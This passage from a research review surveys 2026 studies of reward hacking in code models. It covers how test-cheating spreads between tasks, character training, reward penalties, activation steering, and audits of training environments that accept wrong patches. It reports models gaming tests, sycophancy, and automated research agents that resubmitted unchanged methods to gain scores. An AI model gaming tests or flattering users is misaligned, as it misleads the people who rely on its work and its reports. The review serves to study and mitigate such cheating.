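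The new tasks also closely resembled the old ones in form. The model again received a program file, a test file, and a prompt saying that only passing the test would count. The experiment shows that the habit spread from arithmetic to ordinary functions in this format, but not how often the models would cheat for a user who asks for a function in plain words.

Another experiment suggests that cheating can spread between code and other kinds of task. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy) raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training it to cheat on code raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Detectors carried over less well, scoring only 0.55 to 0.62 when moved between code and another kind of task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

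### Teaching a model not to cheat

If a tendency to cheat can spread from one task to another, a principle against cheating might spread too. Character training tries to teach such principles by training a model on a written description of how it should behave. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave this training to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Their description had five rules, including never to game an evaluation. They trained the model on documents about the rules, then on answers that followed them, and finally with reinforcement learning in which another model rewarded answers that followed the rules.

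The researchers measured cheating on *ImpossibleBench* and on School of Reward Hacks, a set of written tasks with easily exploited grading. In one task, the model is asked to write a thank-you note and told that its score depends on the number of words like "grateful". Character training reduced cheating on these written tasks, but on the *ImpossibleBench* repository tasks, the trained models cheated about as often as the original. The rule therefore had not carried over to agentic coding even before the researchers put it under pressure.

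They then trained the models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on the *LiveCodeBench* half of *ImpossibleBench* rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat on *ImpossibleBench*, but on the written tasks they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. So the effect of character training lasted on the written tasks, but not on the coding tasks, where the later training rewarded cheating.

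Khursheed and colleagues also tried to maintain the rule by mixing questions about it into the coding training. About a quarter of each training step rewarded answers that followed the rules, and some of these questions were about gaming a measure. The models cheated on code just as much as they did without the questions. Evidently, a model can learn to give the right answer in conversation without applying it when it edits a repository. The researchers acknowledge that practicing the rule within coding tasks might work better.

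The study used one modest-sized model, and every coding environment in the second stage was open to cheating. Real training would probably contain fewer such environments and so put less pressure on the rule.

### Penalties that carry over to new tasks

Direct penalties for cheating have transferred better, at least between coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles with these rewards:

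| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Test passes and the puzzle is solved | 1 |
| Test passes through cheating | 1 − p |
| Test fails | 0 |

The experiments used values of p from 0.25 to 0.75. As the penalty rose, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode, although the training contained only arithmetic puzzles. Among these studies, this is the clearest evidence that training against cheating in one coding setting can reduce it in another.

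The penalties applied while the model was learning to cheat, so the result is better evidence that they can prevent cheating than that they can remove it. Nobody tested them on a model that already cheated. The cheating rate on HumanEval also remained well above the 3% measured before the training. One possible reason is that even with the penalty p at 0.75, a cheat earned a reward of 0.25 and an honest failure earned nothing, so a model that couldn't solve a puzzle still got more reward by cheating.

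Instructions not to tamper were less effective than penalties. When the researchers added a ban on tampering to the training prompt, cheating fell quickly, but the rate of honest solutions also fell, to about 40% with mild wording and to zero with strict wording. Removing the 190 or so cheats from the worked examples worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other condition.

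*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares ways to discourage cheating during training on LeetCode tasks. It uses HumanEval and MBPP to check whether the methods damage ordinary coding ability. This check can reveal side effects, but it may not show whether a model would cheat on HumanEval, because its pass rate could be the same either way.

### Correcting the model while it runs

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, left the weights of Qwen3.5-27B unchanged and corrected its internal calculations instead. They compared the vectors inside the model when its reasoning moved towards cheating with those when it decided against it. The difference gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. While the model works, the method replaces its current vector h with

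h − max(0, v · h − τ) v

where v · h measures how far the vector points towards cheating and τ is a threshold. If τ is 3 and the measure is 5, the correction brings it down to 3. If the measure is 1, nothing changes.

Without a correction, the model cheated on 27% of its *ImpossibleBench* tasks and solved 75% of the original problems. Corrections of this kind lowered cheating to 3% or less without significantly reducing the model's ability. A prompt with rules against cheating worked equally well, with a cheating rate of 2%, though Meek and colleagues expect prompts to lose their effect over long sessions.

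Applying the same directions to 309 questions from School of Reward Hacks that involved no code also reduced cheating, after new thresholds had been chosen using 91 other questions. The most effective correction on these questions also used a direction refitted with new example answers. A developer could therefore reuse much of the work from coding, but would still need some examples from each new area. The results come from one model and a small number of recorded sessions.

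### Fixes found by automated researchers

In the broadest test of transfer, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

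(new score − old score) / (best possible score − old score)

A rise from 60 to 80 out of 100 counts as 0.5 because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. A geometric mean combines these values across benchmarks. It is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't succeed by fitting only one of them.

For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced almost all of the behaviours in audits that used another model to try to provoke them in conversations of up to five turns. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

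None of the ten behaviours is defined as a coding failure. The closest is reward hacking, which Chen and colleagues define as exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. That definition includes test cheating, but it also includes the padded thank-you note. The study is therefore evidence that fixes for such behaviour can transfer, but not that they reduce test cheating. The checks for side effects tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, so they could miss damage to coding.

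The automated researchers also cheated sometimes, and 2.4% of the 1,601 recorded runs were excluded for this reason. In some of these runs, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score.

### Flawed graders can teach the habit again

A fix may not last if later training rewards cheating, as happened to the character-trained models. The risk depends on how often ordinary training environments accept wrong programs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the issue, then ran each patch alongside the official fix. For 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the official fix. The first version, from June 2026, reported 28.6%, but the supposed exploits on three of the tasks turned out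 to be the official fix.

With a stronger model as the attacker, the share rose to 57.8%, or 32.0% if the attacker couldn't see part of the official fix. A different result can still be correct, since an issue can have several valid fixes. If only differences on inputs described in the issue count, the shares are 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one when it could see the official fix. OpenAI found the opposite fault in the same benchmark, where some tests reject correct solutions.

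Rajan also checked patches that had already passed such tests and become training data for coding agents. In three public collections, language models judged 6.9%, 5.4% and 2.3% of the sampled patches to be wrong fixes. No person checked these judgments, and the share for the first collection ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% across two reviews.

All of these shares are higher than the 1.2% that was enough to prepare Qwen2.5-7B for cheating, but they measure different things. Every faulty example in the arithmetic data was a cheat. Some patches in the public collections recognised the test's particular inputs, but many were incomplete fixes that happened to pass. Rajan makes no claim about how these patches affect training.

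One experiment found that weak tests did little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares models trained with tests that let some wrong programs pass to models trained with stricter tests, with five runs of each. On 292 new tasks, the results ruled out a loss of 1.5 percentage points or more from the weak tests. The share of false passes was 14.5% early in training and 15.2% at the end, with no clear upward trend.

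This fits the arithmetic experiment better than it first appears to, because most models there didn't learn to cheat from the reward alone. A likely explanation is that false passes on ordinary tasks come from many unrelated mistakes, so rewarding them doesn't strengthen any single habit, while rewarding a cheat that works on every task does. If so, weak tests are most dangerous when a model has already learned such a cheat, for example from another model's worked examples.

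Developers can look for weak tests before training begins. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), they had an agent attack the coding environments, fixed the gaps it found, and repeated this until it found no more. Such a search can still miss gaps, since Rajan found that a stronger attacker broke more than twice as many tasks as a weaker one. Even in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 of 100 sampled tasks could still be passed by cheating.
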